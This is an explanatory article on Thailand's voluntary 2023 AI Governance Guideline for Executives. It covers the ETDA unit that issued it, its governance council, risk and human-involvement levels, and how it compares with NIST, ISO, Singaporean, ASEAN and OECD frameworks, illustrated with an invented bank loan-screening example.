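# Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executives

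## What the guideline is and why Thailand issued it

The AI Governance Guideline for Executives is a voluntary guide for the heads of organisations in Thailand that use artificial intelligence (AI) or are considering it. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which sits under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, published it in 2023. ETDA's *Thailand’s AI Governance Guideline for Executive* (2023), an English slide presentation of the guideline, defines AI governance as the policies, procedures and tools for keeping an organisation's use of AI responsible. The guideline groups these under structure, strategy and daily operation. Thailand's entry for the guideline in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025), lists it as active and non-binding.

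Non-binding guidance like this is soft law, which means official advice that an organisation can ignore without legal penalty. Until recently, Thailand had little else that dealt with AI specifically. ETDA's senior adviser, Sak Segkhoonthod, said in June 2025 that AI rules had so far rested on soft laws or guidelines (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025, *An intelligent approach to AI governance*).

Officials chose this course deliberately. ETDA's executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, admitted in The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* that Thai authorities lacked experience with AI. Chaichana said that rushing to govern it might "abort the technology before it is born", so the agency would mainly watch what developed countries did. Sak similarly told the Bangkok Post around the end of 2024 that the technology was moving fast and that too much regulation could disrupt the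 businesses growing up around it.

Ordinary law still applies to AI in the meantime. The same Bangkok Post article lists the data protection law, intellectual property rights and the Computer Crime Act as grounds for liability. A hospital that ignores the guideline breaks no rule by doing so, but it may well be liable under data protection law if its AI system exposes patient records. The voluntary period may be ending for state bodies, since GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports a plan to bind them.

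### ETDA and its AI governance unit

The National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC, 2022) describes ETDA as an agency that promotes a safe and reliable environment for electronic transactions. Its main concern, trust in online transactions, also led it to AI. According to The Story Thailand's *ETDA launches AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) with partners in healthcare sector*, ETDA expected better-governed AI to raise confidence in electronic transactions, especially among foreign investors. Chaichana could also point to the 2021 Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index, in which Thailand ranked 59th of 160 countries and scored 52.63, above the world average of 47.42, but fell below the average on governance and ethics.

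On 8 November 2022, ETDA launched the AI Governance Clinic (AIGC), which later wrote the guideline. NECTEC and two health bodies, the Department of Medical Services and the Department of Health Service Support, signed a memorandum of understanding with ETDA that day. The clinic started with health because Thai medicine was already using AI for diagnosis, screening and treatment. The Technical University of Munich's *Insights from Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand* describes the clinic as a joint creation with ETDA and Digital Asia Hub Thailand, and names the university's Urs Gasser among those who helped incubate it.

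Sak gave the unit four missions at the launch:

- to develop a framework for AI governance that suits Thailand and agrees with international standards;
- to advise on AI policy and governance;
- to produce and spread knowledge about the well-governed use of AI;
- to build a network of Thai and foreign experts.

The official wording, repeated in the Government Public Relations Department's *AI Governance Clinic (AIGC)*, links both the framework and the advice to electronic transactions. In practice, the unit has interpreted its mandate broadly. News items on ETDA's AIGC page report training or advice for a life insurer, trainers at the industrial group SCG, a medical faculty and the banking sector.

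Two outside groups support the staff. The International Policy Advisory Panel advises the AIGC on developing governance, publications and training. ETDA's page lists nine members, seven from universities abroad (including Gasser) and two from Thailand. The expert fellows do more of the daily work. They write research, develop courses and give consultations. The 21 fellows listed include Sak, along with lawyers, computer scientists, medical researchers and company heads.

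The unit's name has changed since 2022, and sources disagree on when. It was called the AI Governance Clinic at its launch and in most coverage through 2023. By 30 October 2024 it was the AI Governance Center, the name used in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DE and ETDA Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organisations* (2024), which records the release of a separate guideline on generative AI. Both names have the same acronym, so the change is easy to miss, and later writers use the new name for earlier events. The Bangkok Post says the "Centre" opened in 2022. Thailand's own OECD entry for the unit, *AI Governance Center* (2025), effectively does the same by tracing the Center to the national AI strategy without mentioning a Clinic.

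The next name, AI Governance Practice Center or AIGPC, is harder to date:

| When | What the source reports |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Thailand "formally proposed" the AIGPC at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok |
| 25 June 2025 | ETDA announced its "Official Launch" |
| 19 December 2025 | Mahidol University held a seminar with the "AI Governance Center" |
| 22 June 2026 | ETDA described the AIGC as "set to become" the AIGPC |
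| July 2026 | The digital minister cited the establishment of the AIGPC in Geneva |

The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025) reports the proposal, and ETDA's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025) reports the launch a day later. The seminar notice is by ICT Mahidol (2025), the university's information technology faculty, and the minister's speech appears in a statement by Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The most useful source is ETDA's June 2026 release, *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice*, which shows that ETDA was still restructuring the unit's mission and operations for a regional role. The 2025 "launch" therefore looks like the announcement of a plan, with the change itself following in 2026. ETDA also wants UNESCO to recognise the AIGPC as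 a Category 2 Center, a status for institutes that work under UNESCO's auspices without belonging to it, and expects that process to run into early 2028.

### The two national documents behind it

ETDA's slides place the guideline under two older national texts, a statement of ethics and a development plan.

The ethics text is the *Thailand AI Ethics Guideline*, which the Thai cabinet approved in 2021. Supaporn Kiattisin and three colleagues from Mahidol University's engineering faculty wrote it, and the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission issued it. It sets out six principles: competitiveness and sustainable development; laws, ethics and international standards; transparency and accountability; security and privacy; fairness; and reliability.

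Several of these cover more than their titles suggest. Under laws and ethics, a human should remain the decision-maker, and AI should not determine the course of a person's life. Transparency includes tracing what a system did and diagnosing why it failed. Accountability falls on researchers, designers, developers, providers and users, each according to their duties. For security, people need to be able to intervene in a system to control its risks, and states should cooperate to avoid a race to build lethal autonomous weapons. Fairness includes avoiding monopoly as well as reducing bias, and those responsible should be able to prove that important decisions were fair.

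Competitiveness differs from the other items on the list because it concerns national prosperity and new industries, which many people would consider economic policy. Its being listed first fits ETDA's later habit of presenting governance as good for business.

The AI Governance Guideline for Executives bases many of its warnings on cases from abroad. It cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours in 2016 because users had taught it to post abuse. It also cites COMPAS, a program in American courts that rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white ones, and the protest by more than 3,000 Google employees against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video.

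The guideline follows its principles and five case studies with a method for putting the principles into practice. An organisation first sets targets by deciding which principles apply, which roles it plays and what level of maturity it wants to reach. It then selects matching activities, carries them out and tracks indicators. The activities come from a catalogue of 39 processes: six for regulators and policymakers, 28 for researchers, developers and service providers, and five for users. They include impact assessment, vendor management and "configuration management". The whole document is more than 100 pages long.

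Thailand's OECD entry for the 2023 guideline says that implementation of the earlier AI Ethics Guideline was limited, and that ETDA meant its document to be more practical and easier to understand, for leaders to follow voluntarily. The entry gives no figures and dates from two years after the 2023 guideline, so it is better evidence of what the government thought than of how many organisations had tried the older one. But this official explanation is plausible, because the older guideline sorts its readers into regulators, builders and users. A chief executive who buys an AI system and has to answer for it doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

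The TUM note also calls turning abstract principles into practice "far from trivial", especially where resources are short. Sak told the Bangkok Post that organisations had sent the AIGC numerous questions about whether they could legally and ethically use tools such as ChatGPT.

The AI Ethics Guideline lists Supaporn Kiattisin first among its authors, and Supaporn is also one of the AIGC's expert fellows. ETDA credits the English slides only to the "AIGC team", so it is unclear whether Supaporn helped write the 2023 guideline. But the unit had access to someone who had worked on the earlier text and presumably knew what organisations found hard about it.

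The development plan is the National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027. The cabinet approved it in 2022, the year in which Thailand also set up a National AI Committee with the prime minister in the chair. The plan has five strands:

1. ethics, law and social effects;
2. infrastructure;
3. human capability;
4. technology and innovation;
5. promotion of AI use.

Governance belongs to the ethics and law strand. NECTEC describes that strand's strategy as adopting AI with governance, alongside laws and regulations, so that users recognise their social responsibility. This strategy gave ETDA its mandate, and according to Thailand's OECD entry for the AIGC, the government founded the unit under the plan. The other four strands aim to expand AI faster. A document that focused on what executives should avoid would have fitted poorly with those aims, which helps explain why the guideline's stated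 aim is responsible and ethical AI "while maintaining business objectives".

### Launch and first rollout

The earliest firm date for the guideline is 28 August 2023. On that day, according to DataGuidance's *Thailand* (2023), ETDA issued a press release about its efforts to get executives to adopt the document. The release was about adoption, so the guideline itself must have existed by then, though the OECD entry gives only the year of publication. (The same entry has 2021 as the "start year", which is the date of the AI Ethics Guideline.)

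ETDA invited representatives of health care, finance and government to discuss how organisations might use the guideline and which laws and rules each sector might need later. OpenGov Asia (2023) reports more than 33 partners. The choice of sectors makes sense because a wrong diagnosis, a refused loan or a mistaken decision on a benefit directly harms a person, and hospitals and banks in Thailand, as elsewhere, already answer to their own regulators.

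ETDA also signed a memorandum of understanding with Mahidol University for a pilot that, according to DataGuidance, was to apply the guideline in medicine. Mahidol was a natural partner because people from the university had written the AI Ethics Guideline and several of the AIGC's expert fellows came from there.

Training began within a month, on 20 September 2023, when Sak and a team from the AIGC taught a session on AI governance for executives at Mahidol's information technology faculty. The faculty organised it with partners in a project on AI-based medical diagnosis (ICT Mahidol, 2023), and participants could attend in person or online. A second article by OpenGov Asia (2023) describes lectures and workshops in which participants applied three tools to cases from Mahidol's own departments: a readiness scan, a template for describing a proposed use of AI, and a risk assessment. Neither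 account reports what the participants concluded or whether any department changed its practice afterwards.

ETDA was still introducing the guideline to businesses a year later. In The Reporter Asia's *ETDA Promotes Ethical AI Use in Thailand* (2024), Sak stressed that AI was also for small firms and start-ups. By then, ETDA was planning companion guidelines on generative AI, AI roadmaps, procurement and job redesign. The one on generative AI appeared that October as the Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations, which is a separate document despite its similar title.

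The full text of the 2023 guideline is in Thai, under a title that translates roughly as "Guideline for applying artificial intelligence with good governance, for executives of organisations", and ETDA offered it for public download. The AIGC team's English presentation condenses it into 18 slides of headings, diagrams, short lists and examples. This account of the guideline's contents is based on the English slides, which are ETDA's own summary and cover all three parts. However, much of the slides' detail comes as examples, which leaves organisations considerable freedom to decide what following the guideline would involve.

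## What the guideline tells an organisation to do

ETDA considers an organisation's use of AI responsible when it achieves the business objective, follows the AI ethics principles, complies with the law and keeps risk within the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk it has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims. To meet these conditions, the organisation puts a body in charge, chooses its uses of AI and manages their risks, and then oversees the systems day to day.

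Suppose a medium-sized Thai bank wants to use AI to screen personal loan applications. It receives 10,000 a month, and applicants wait five days for an answer. A model trained on past loans could estimate in seconds how likely each applicant is to repay. The bank and its figures are invented to illustrate the steps, and the example isn't ETDA's.

### The governing structure

The bank would start with an AI governance council, which directs, monitors and evaluates its use of AI. At a minimum, ETDA wants the council to include one top executive with the authority to set direction and provide resources, plus executives or representatives from relevant teams such as legal, compliance, business and technical. Regulators or experts in the field can join if necessary. Membership may vary with the organisation's size, staffing, legal obligations and risks.

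An organisation can also give the job to a body it already has, such as an ethics board or a governance, risk and compliance team. The bank would probably do this, since a committee that handles credit risk already knows about lending, though it would still need someone who understands the model. Inviting the regulator could create a conflict of interest, because a central bank official who helped approve the system might later have to supervise the bank that runs it. ETDA's slides don't address that conflict.

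The council's work is a cycle of direction, monitoring and evaluation. In direction, it sets the AI strategy, policies and procedures, and manages risk in line with the organisation's appetite. Monitoring means checking whether the AI achieves its purpose, how well it performs, and whether it conforms to internal policy, the ethics principles and the law. In evaluation, the council considers overall effectiveness, impact and sustainability, including whether the governance arrangements work, and tells staff and stakeholders about future improvements.

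At the bank, direction might produce a rule that the model may not use an applicant's religion. Monitoring might be a monthly report on refusals, and evaluation a yearly review of whether faster answers have justified the cost. The slides don't cover how often the council should meet or whether the compliance member can veto a launch. They also don't mention an independent reviewer, so the council evaluates arrangements it set up. A bank could ask its internal auditors to take that role.

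ETDA divides duties between two levels:

- **Strategic level:** approve strategies, goals and policies; make decisions about the use of AI; ensure compliance with internal and external requirements; oversee risk controls.
- **Implementation level:** create the roadmap; design the system; prepare data; build, test and deploy models; monitor performance; establish security measures.

The list of duties suggests that most of the accountability falls on senior management. If the bank's model refuses sound applicants because an engineer mislabelled the data, the engineer has failed in an implementation duty. But the executives approved the system and were supposed to oversee its risks, so they can't dismiss the failure as a technical matter. The slides don't require an organisation to name one person who answers for each system, and they use the word "accountability" only in the title of an ethics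 principle.

Loan officers who rely on the model's scores fit neither level, because they don't set policy or build anything. The AIGC later gave such people a role when it covered generative AI. *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (Segkhoonthod et al., 2024) suggests that users check outputs before using them and report errors to their superiors. The bank could easily adopt the same rule for loan scores.

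The structure also includes staff training in business, technology and compliance. ETDA's business topics include AI fundamentals, project management and business transformation. The technology topics range from data management and statistics to programming, deep learning and generative AI, and the compliance topics cover data governance, legal and ethical implications, and risk management. The slides give these topics as examples and don't match them to particular jobs. The bank's chief executive doesn't need to know programming, but anyone who votes on the loan model should know enough statistics to ask who is harmed by its errors.

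### Choosing a use for AI

The strategy part has four steps:

1. Identify areas where AI can add value.
2. Identify use cases and objectives, in order of importance and readiness.
3. Develop a data strategy to support the use of AI.
4. Develop an AI roadmap and a prototype.

For the first step, ETDA advises considering the benefits, the fit with the organisation's goals, and the limitations and challenges. The bank might compare loan screening with fraud detection and a customer service chatbot. In the second step, it would probably find that loan screening is the most important but the chatbot is closer to ready. ETDA gives no rule for weighing importance against readiness. Suppose the bank chooses loan screening anyway and aims to answer applications within a day without increasing defaults.

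This project could go wrong in its data strategy. The bank knows which past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. A model trained only on those records would reproduce earlier loan officers' judgements about who deserved a loan. The bank might deal with this by lending small sums to some applicants it would normally refuse and recording whether they repay. ETDA's heading is broad enough to include such a plan, but an executive would need to know about the problem already to think of it.

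The roadmap would then set the order of work, and the bank could run a prototype on last year's applications to compare its results with the officers' decisions. Risk management comes after these steps in the guideline, but the slides don't specify whether the risk assessment has to come before the prototype. Even a prototype would use real people's financial records, so a cautious bank would make an initial risk assessment before giving its engineers access to them.

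### Managing the risks

Risk assessment covers negative effects on individuals, organisations and society at large. ETDA lists six example risks, shown here with a constructed illustration of each at the bank:

| ETDA's example | How it might arise in loan screening |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Criminals steal the model's data or tamper with it |
| Privacy | Staff reuse applicants' records for an unrelated purpose |
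| Data quality | Outdated income figures make sound applicants look weak |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | The model refuses people from some districts more often than their repayment records justify |
| Non-compliance | The bank breaks a lending or data protection rule |
| Trust and reputation | Customers leave after hearing about unexplained refusals |

The list doesn't include a lender's most basic worry, that the model will misjudge who repays even when the data are good, so the bank would have to add it.

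The organisation should then put controls on every activity in the AI lifecycle to keep its risks within its risk appetite. ETDA refers readers to two international risk frameworks they can adapt for this.

One difficulty with risk appetite is that the organisation sets it, while other people may suffer the harm. Suppose 8,000 of the bank's 10,000 monthly applicants would repay, and the model wrongly refuses 2% of those 8,000, or 160 people a month. If the bank would have earned 3,000 baht on each loan, it gives up 480,000 baht a month, which it might gladly accept in return for quicker decisions. Some of the 160 may then borrow from a far more expensive lender.

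The bank's loss would also be the same if all 160 were market traders with irregular incomes, so a risk limit in baht would never reveal the pattern. ETDA's requirements on ethics and law should in principle catch such cases. But the slides don't explain how to count harm to outsiders when setting the risk appetite, and a council that considers only the bank's losses could believe it had done its job.

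### How far people stay involved

The one risk control that the slides describe in detail is the level of human involvement, meaning how far people decide, supervise or stay out of an AI system's decisions. ETDA defines three levels:

| Level | Who decides | Can people intervene? | ETDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People make all decisions; AI only provides recommendations or information | Yes | AI that helps doctors analyse factors and diagnose disease |
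| Human-over-the-loop | AI can work or decide automatically | Yes, they can step in or stop it | Visual inspection of product quality, which staff can pause if they detect errors |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI can work or decide automatically | No | Chatbots, and product recommendations based on customer behaviour |

The bank could technically use any of the three. An officer could decide every application with the model's score on the screen. The model could approve and refuse applicants by itself while staff monitored it and overrode it where necessary. It could also give instant answers that nobody could change.

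ETDA suggests four factors for choosing a level: the level of risk, how severe the negative consequences could be, whether the organisation can remedy them, and how feasible it is for people to intervene. The organisation should then get relevant stakeholders to accept its choice.

At the bank, the first two factors favour close involvement, since the model will make some mistakes and a wrong refusal can seriously hurt a household. The third is less clear, because the bank can reverse a refusal next week, but by then the applicant may have missed a hospital bill or a school fee. The fourth depends on volume. With about 20 working days a month, officers would have to decide 500 applications a day. Twenty-five officers could manage that at 20 each, but five could not.

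So a well-staffed bank might choose human-in-the-loop while a poorly staffed one chooses human-over-the-loop for the same loans, and both could truthfully claim to have followed the guideline. The slides give no scores, weights or thresholds for the factors, and ETDA says the choice "may be based" on them. The factors also overlap. Risk usually combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, as it does in Segkhoonthod and colleagues' later advice on generative AI, so an organisation that scored all four factors separately would probably count severity twice.

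The fourth factor is the most troublesome because it can conflict with the others. If people can't feasibly check a system's decisions, that might be a reason to accept less human involvement. But if the possible harm is severe and irreversible, it might equally be a reason not to use the system. ETDA doesn't say which should prevail.

The definitions depend on what people are able to do, which may differ from what they actually do. If the bank's model refuses applicants automatically and a manager can stop it, the system counts as human-over-the-loop even if the manager never looks at a refusal. An officer who accepts every recommendation without reading the file still satisfies the wording of human-in-the-loop. The AIGC knew of this second problem by 2024, because Segkhoonthod and colleagues list excessive trust in unchecked results among the risks of generative AI.

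The bank could avoid some of this by letting the model approve the clearest cases automatically and having officers decide the rest, so that no one gets a refusal from a machine alone. The slides neither discuss nor rule out this kind of mixed arrangement. It's probably the most sensible choice for loans, because it leaves officers more time for the decisions that can hurt an applicant.

### Running the system and informing its users

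The lifecycle in the operation part begins with solution design, data preparation and model building. Deployment, monitoring and evaluation follow, and eventually the organisation retires the model. The organisation follows its objectives for using AI throughout, and ETDA expects the council to govern the whole process.

The bank would decide at the design stage which applications to approve automatically and which to send to officers. Engineers would then clean the loan records, build the model and put it into service. After six months, monitoring might show that defaults had risen because interest rates had changed and the old records no longer predicted repayment well. The council would evaluate the result and either send the model back for redesign or retire it. Segkhoonthod and colleagues describe the last stage, retirement, as ending the use of AI that doesn't meet its goals. On that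 wording, a model that met the bank's targets for speed and defaults could stay in service even if it treated some applicants unfairly, unless the bank had made fairness one of the goals.

The lifecycle suits an organisation that builds its own models better than one that buys them. Many banks would get a loan model from a supplier that has already designed and trained it and may not want to disclose much about either step. The slides have no stage for choosing a supplier or checking what it sells. ETDA's plan for a companion guideline on procurement suggests it recognised the need.

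The second half of the operation part concerns what an organisation tells people. ETDA recommends that it:

- publish its policies on AI usage, security and privacy;
- explain how to use the AI, its restrictions, capabilities and limitations, and the consequences of its decisions;
- inform users when AI is in use or providing a service;
- provide procedures for stopping AI-related functions, "if allowed";
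- open a channel for feedback, problems and errors.

The "users" of a loan screening system could mean the loan officers who operate it or the applicants, who live with the results but may never see the system. If the bank counts only its officers as users, it could follow the third recommendation without telling any applicants that AI had assessed them. ETDA presents these measures as ways to increase transparency, so counting applicants as users seems closer to its purpose.

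A refused applicant who knows about the AI can complain through the feedback channel, but the bank decides how to respond. The slides mention no deadline for a reply, no review by a person and no duty to correct a wrong decision. The bank also doesn't have to give reasons for an individual refusal, since a general explanation of what AI decisions can lead to would be enough. The bank could give applicants the right to have an officer reconsider their case, and would need to do so if it wanted to claim that it can remedy its mistakes.

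The advice on stopping AI looks inconsistent with human-out-of-the-loop, the level at which people cannot intervene or stop the operation, unless the two refer to different actions. "Cannot intervene" could mean that nobody steps into individual decisions while the system is running, and stopping an AI function could mean that one customer opts out of it. For example, a shopper might switch off personalised recommendations even though no employee can correct them one by one. The lifecycle supports this reading, because an organisation couldn't retire a model it couldn't shut down.

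ETDA doesn't draw this distinction itself, and it doesn't say whether "if allowed" refers to permission from the organisation, the law or the system's design. The overview slide lists "how to disable AI" among the things to tell users, without the condition. For a loan applicant, switching off the AI would have to mean getting a decision from an officer. A bank that had automated everything and dismissed its officers could reply that it doesn't allow this, and its applicants would have no alternative to a system that no person can correct.

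### The three toolkits

ETDA names three toolkits to support this work: a readiness assessment, a use case canvas and a risk assessment. The slides don't describe what the toolkits contain, but their names and ETDA's other work give some idea of their purpose.

The readiness assessment is also called the AI Readiness Scan (AIRS) in Thailand's OECD entry, *AI Governance Center*. The best clue to its likely scope is ETDA's *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024), a survey that divides readiness into five areas: strategy and organisational capability, infrastructure and data, people, technology, and governance. The survey is separate from the scan, which may use different areas. Measured on the survey's five, the bank might do well on data and badly on people, which would be a reason to train staff before building anything.

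In business planning, a canvas is usually a single page with a box for each question about a proposal. The bank could use one in the second step of its strategy to set out the purpose, benefits and limitations of loan screening beside those of the chatbot. This would make the ranking easier to defend, particularly if the council had to explain why it chose the riskier project.

The four factors lack scores and thresholds, which would naturally belong in the risk assessment. The full Thai guideline or the toolkit may contain a scale that ETDA left out of its slides. The Thai summary of the framework by Segkhoonthod and colleagues has no scale. They advise matching human involvement in generative AI to the level of risk and possible harm, but they call this only a broad framework and tell organisations to analyse the risks in their own context. By contrast, SEC Thailand's *Artificial Intelligence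 Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026), which the securities regulator wrote for the capital market, has an appendix on risk criteria and scoring.

A real bank would therefore need more than ETDA's guideline to settle its loan project. It would also consult the Bank of Thailand's AI risk management guidelines of September 2025, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists among Thai AI rules and guidance. It could ask the AIGC's expert fellows for help with the ETDA guideline itself.

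## Which international models the guideline draws on

ETDA's slides name only two foreign models, both about risk. They are the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023, guidance on AI risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Much of the rest closely resembles a Singaporean framework that the slides don't mention.

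### The two frameworks ETDA names

NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023, a few months before the guideline. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. To govern, the bank in the loan example would decide who answers for the model. To map, it would work out whom the model affects, including the people it refuses. To measure, it would test how often the model wrongly refuses applicants and whether some groups suffer more of the errors. To manage, it would decide which problems to fix first. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so the bank would have to judge for itself whether 160 wrongful refusals a month are too many.

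As ETDA notes, ISO/IEC 23894 extends ISO 31000:2018, a general guide to risk management. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its risk criteria, identifies and analyses its risks, treats them and keeps monitoring the results. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps this process and adds sources of risk particular to AI. A bank that already uses ISO 31000 could extend its procedures, while a small firm with no risk department might prefer NIST's text, which is free. Auditors can't certify an organisation against either document. They can certify one against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard came out in December 2023, after the guideline.

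ETDA offers both frameworks as examples that organisations can adapt. That doesn't prove they shaped the guideline, but some of its wording suggests they did. ETDA describes risk assessment as highlighting "uncertainties or opportunities that may not align with objectives", and ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ETDA also considers harm to individuals, organisations and society, the same three groups that NIST names. The influence seems limited to the risk slides, since the guideline's structure doesn't include NIST's four functions.

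The slides have no bibliography, and Thailand's entry in the OECD database, *AI Governance Guideline for Executives*, mentions no foreign model. No known list of the guideline's sources mentions Singapore or the OECD, though the full Thai text may contain one that does.

Thai documents published before and after the 2023 Guideline for Executives give indirect evidence of its sources. Kiattisin and colleagues list 27 references in the AI Ethics Guideline, including the OECD's recommendation on AI, the European Commission's ethics guidelines, the Beijing AI Principles and Singapore's proposed framework of January 2019. The AIGC's *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* cites Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI and a British government framework, and takes its list of risks, with attribution, from a NIST profile. People working on Thai AI policy were therefore reading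 Singapore's frameworks both before and after 2023, so the AIGC is unlikely to have ignored them that year.

### Singapore's four areas

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) developed its framework from a June 2018 discussion paper. PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) aimed to give industry more certainty and promote AI adoption, which is close to ETDA's own purpose. The second edition came out at Davos on 21 January 2020. It came with a compendium of use cases and a self-assessment guide for organisations, according to PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020). Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists the second edition as Singapore's voluntary guidance for predictive AI. Generative and agentic AI have separate frameworks, and the agentic one was last updated in June 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore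 AI Guidance* (2026).

PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) condenses the framework into four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which both countries belong, later used the same four headings in its voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024). That guide came out too late to be a source for the Thai guideline, although Thai officials may have seen drafts. But it cites the second edition of Singapore's framework, so any detail that appears in both the ASEAN and Thai texts most likely came from Singapore.

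For internal governance, PDPC's summary recommends clear roles and responsibilities, standard procedures for monitoring and managing risks, and staff training. ETDA's structure includes all of these and adds the AI governance council. ASEAN also suggests a central body, but its members might come from ethics, philosophy and science as well as law and technology, and should reflect a range of views in society. Riskier cases can go to a body with more authority. ETDA's minimum council consists only of the organisation's own executives and representatives, so the bank's council might have nobody to speak for refused applicants. Both texts let an organisation adapt an existing committee.

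The evidence that ETDA borrowed from Singapore is strongest in its treatment of human involvement. ETDA calls the middle level "human-over-the-loop", as Singapore does, whereas many writers, and the European Commission's guidelines, call it "human-on-the-loop". ETDA also uses the phrase "the level of human involvement". According to PDPC (2020), the second edition of Singapore's framework added that phrase to the title of this section, which had been "Determining AI Decision-Making Model". ETDA therefore probably worked from the second edition, not the 2019 text that Kiattisin and colleagues cite.

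Singapore distinguishes full human control, supervision with the power to take over, and no human override. The Thai and ASEAN definitions follow the same lines:

| Level | ETDA | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | "Humans control all operations and make all decisions" | "Humans have full control over decision-making" |
| Human-over-the-loop | "humans can still intervene or stop the operations" | "Humans play a supervisory and monitoring role and can intervene" |
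| Human-out-of-the-loop | "humans cannot intervene or stop the operations" | "full control without the option of human override" |

Both texts even use the same examples for two of the levels, medical diagnosis for the first and product recommendations for the last. For the middle level, ETDA uses factory inspection, while ASEAN uses a self-driving car whose driver must be ready to take the wheel.

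The Singapore and ASEAN models differ more in how an organisation chooses a level of human involvement. Corporate Board Member's *A Simple AI Governance Framework In The Age Of ChatGPT* describes Singapore's method as weighing the severity of potential harm against its probability if the AI acts without a human in the loop. ASEAN plots severity and probability on a grid and ties the result to three tiers of risk. Minimal-risk systems can run with little human intervention, medium-risk systems need full or supervisory control, and people should tightly control high-risk systems.

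The bank's wrongful refusals are fairly unlikely but can do severe harm. Under ASEAN's scheme, severity alone can make a system high-risk, so the bank would start with close human control.

The last two of ETDA's four factors, remedy and feasibility, also appear in the ASEAN Guide, where organisations consider them after probability and severity. The ASEAN Guide gives high-speed financial trading as an example where having a human in the loop would not be feasible. Little in the Thai list is original except its arrangement, which puts all four factors on one level and ties none of them to an outcome. Under either text, an understaffed bank could cite feasibility as a reason not to have a human in the loop, but under the ASEAN Guide it would first have to acknowledge that its loan model was high-risk.

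ASEAN also warns of a "rubber stamping risk", where people get so used to a system being right that they miss its occasional errors. It advises them to take the time to assess each output. ETDA's slides don't include this warning.

**Operations management.** The Thai version is less detailed on this topic. PDPC lists minimising bias in data and models, and measures such as explainability, robustness and regular tuning in proportion to risk. ETDA has a lifecycle for the council to govern but names none of these measures within it, and it mentions fairness only among the example risks. ASEAN recommends a risk assessment before any data collection or modelling. Following that advice, the bank would do one before building its prototype. ASEAN also warns against training data that don't represent the people concerned, which might have alerted the bank that it lacked repayment records for people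 it had turned away.

ETDA's guideline, Singapore's framework and ASEAN's guide all favour telling people when AI is in use. ETDA's procedures for stopping AI functions resemble Singapore's advice to consider letting people opt out. The second edition of Singapore's framework also suggests letting people request a review of an AI decision that has materially affected them, whereas ETDA recommends only a feedback channel. For someone refused a loan, the lack of a review process is probably the most important omission. ASEAN's guide adds help for employees adapting to work with AI.

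### What came through from the OECD

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024, so only the first version could have influenced the guideline. That version has five principles for those who build and use AI and five recommendations to governments.

Kiattisin and colleagues put the OECD text first in their reference list but don't credit individual principles to it. Their footnotes on the principles mostly cite news stories and reports about particular incidents. The matches below therefore rest on content:

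| OECD principle (2019) | Nearest Thai ethics principles | What reaches the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Competitiveness and sustainable development | Business objectives; sustainability in the council's evaluation |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Laws, ethics and international standards; fairness; privacy | Compliance duties; fairness and privacy as example risks |
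| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and accountability | Notice of AI use, its limits and consequences |
| Robustness, security and safety | Security and privacy; reliability | Security measures, risk controls and monitoring |
| Accountability | Transparency and accountability | Roles at two levels of the organisation |

Every OECD principle has a Thai counterpart, but the emphasis differs. The Thai guideline replaces inclusive growth with competitiveness in the title of the first principle. The OECD's second principle refers to democratic values, while the Thai text refers to law, dignity, liberties and human rights but not democracy.

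The larger losses occurred between the AI Ethics Guideline and ETDA's 2023 slides. The OECD wants people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome, with plain information about the factors and logic behind it, but the slides include no such provision. They also omit traceability, which Kiattisin and colleagues had covered in detail. Kiattisin and colleagues recommended an audit trail covering the training data, the algorithms chosen, and every change to the code and who made it. They also proposed that independent auditors from inside and outside the organisation check its compliance. ETDA set out to make the older text easier for executives to follow, and it seems to have dropped these demanding parts as a result.

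Human-out-of-the-loop, a level at which nobody can intervene, also seems to conflict with the Thai principles. Kiattisin and colleagues call for both a human decision-maker and a mechanism that lets people intervene to control risks to humans. Reserving this level for harmless uses, such as recommending shoes, could resolve the conflict, but ETDA's slides don't set that limit.

The OECD's 2024 revision calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. ETDA had already included a retirement stage in 2023, but its later explanation of that stage refers to missed goals, not harm.

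### Where the council's cycle comes from

The council's cycle of direction, monitoring and evaluation closely resembles ISO/IEC 38500, the international standard on governing information technology, under which governing bodies evaluate, direct and monitor. They monitor both performance and conformance to policy, and ETDA's slide on monitoring uses the same two terms. A related standard, ISO/IEC 38507:2022, covers AI specifically. driftsys' *ISO-38507* summarises it as guidance for governing bodies on strategic alignment, value, risk and resources. These topics overlap with the council's work, but so would the topics of almost any guide for boards, and ETDA cites neither standard.

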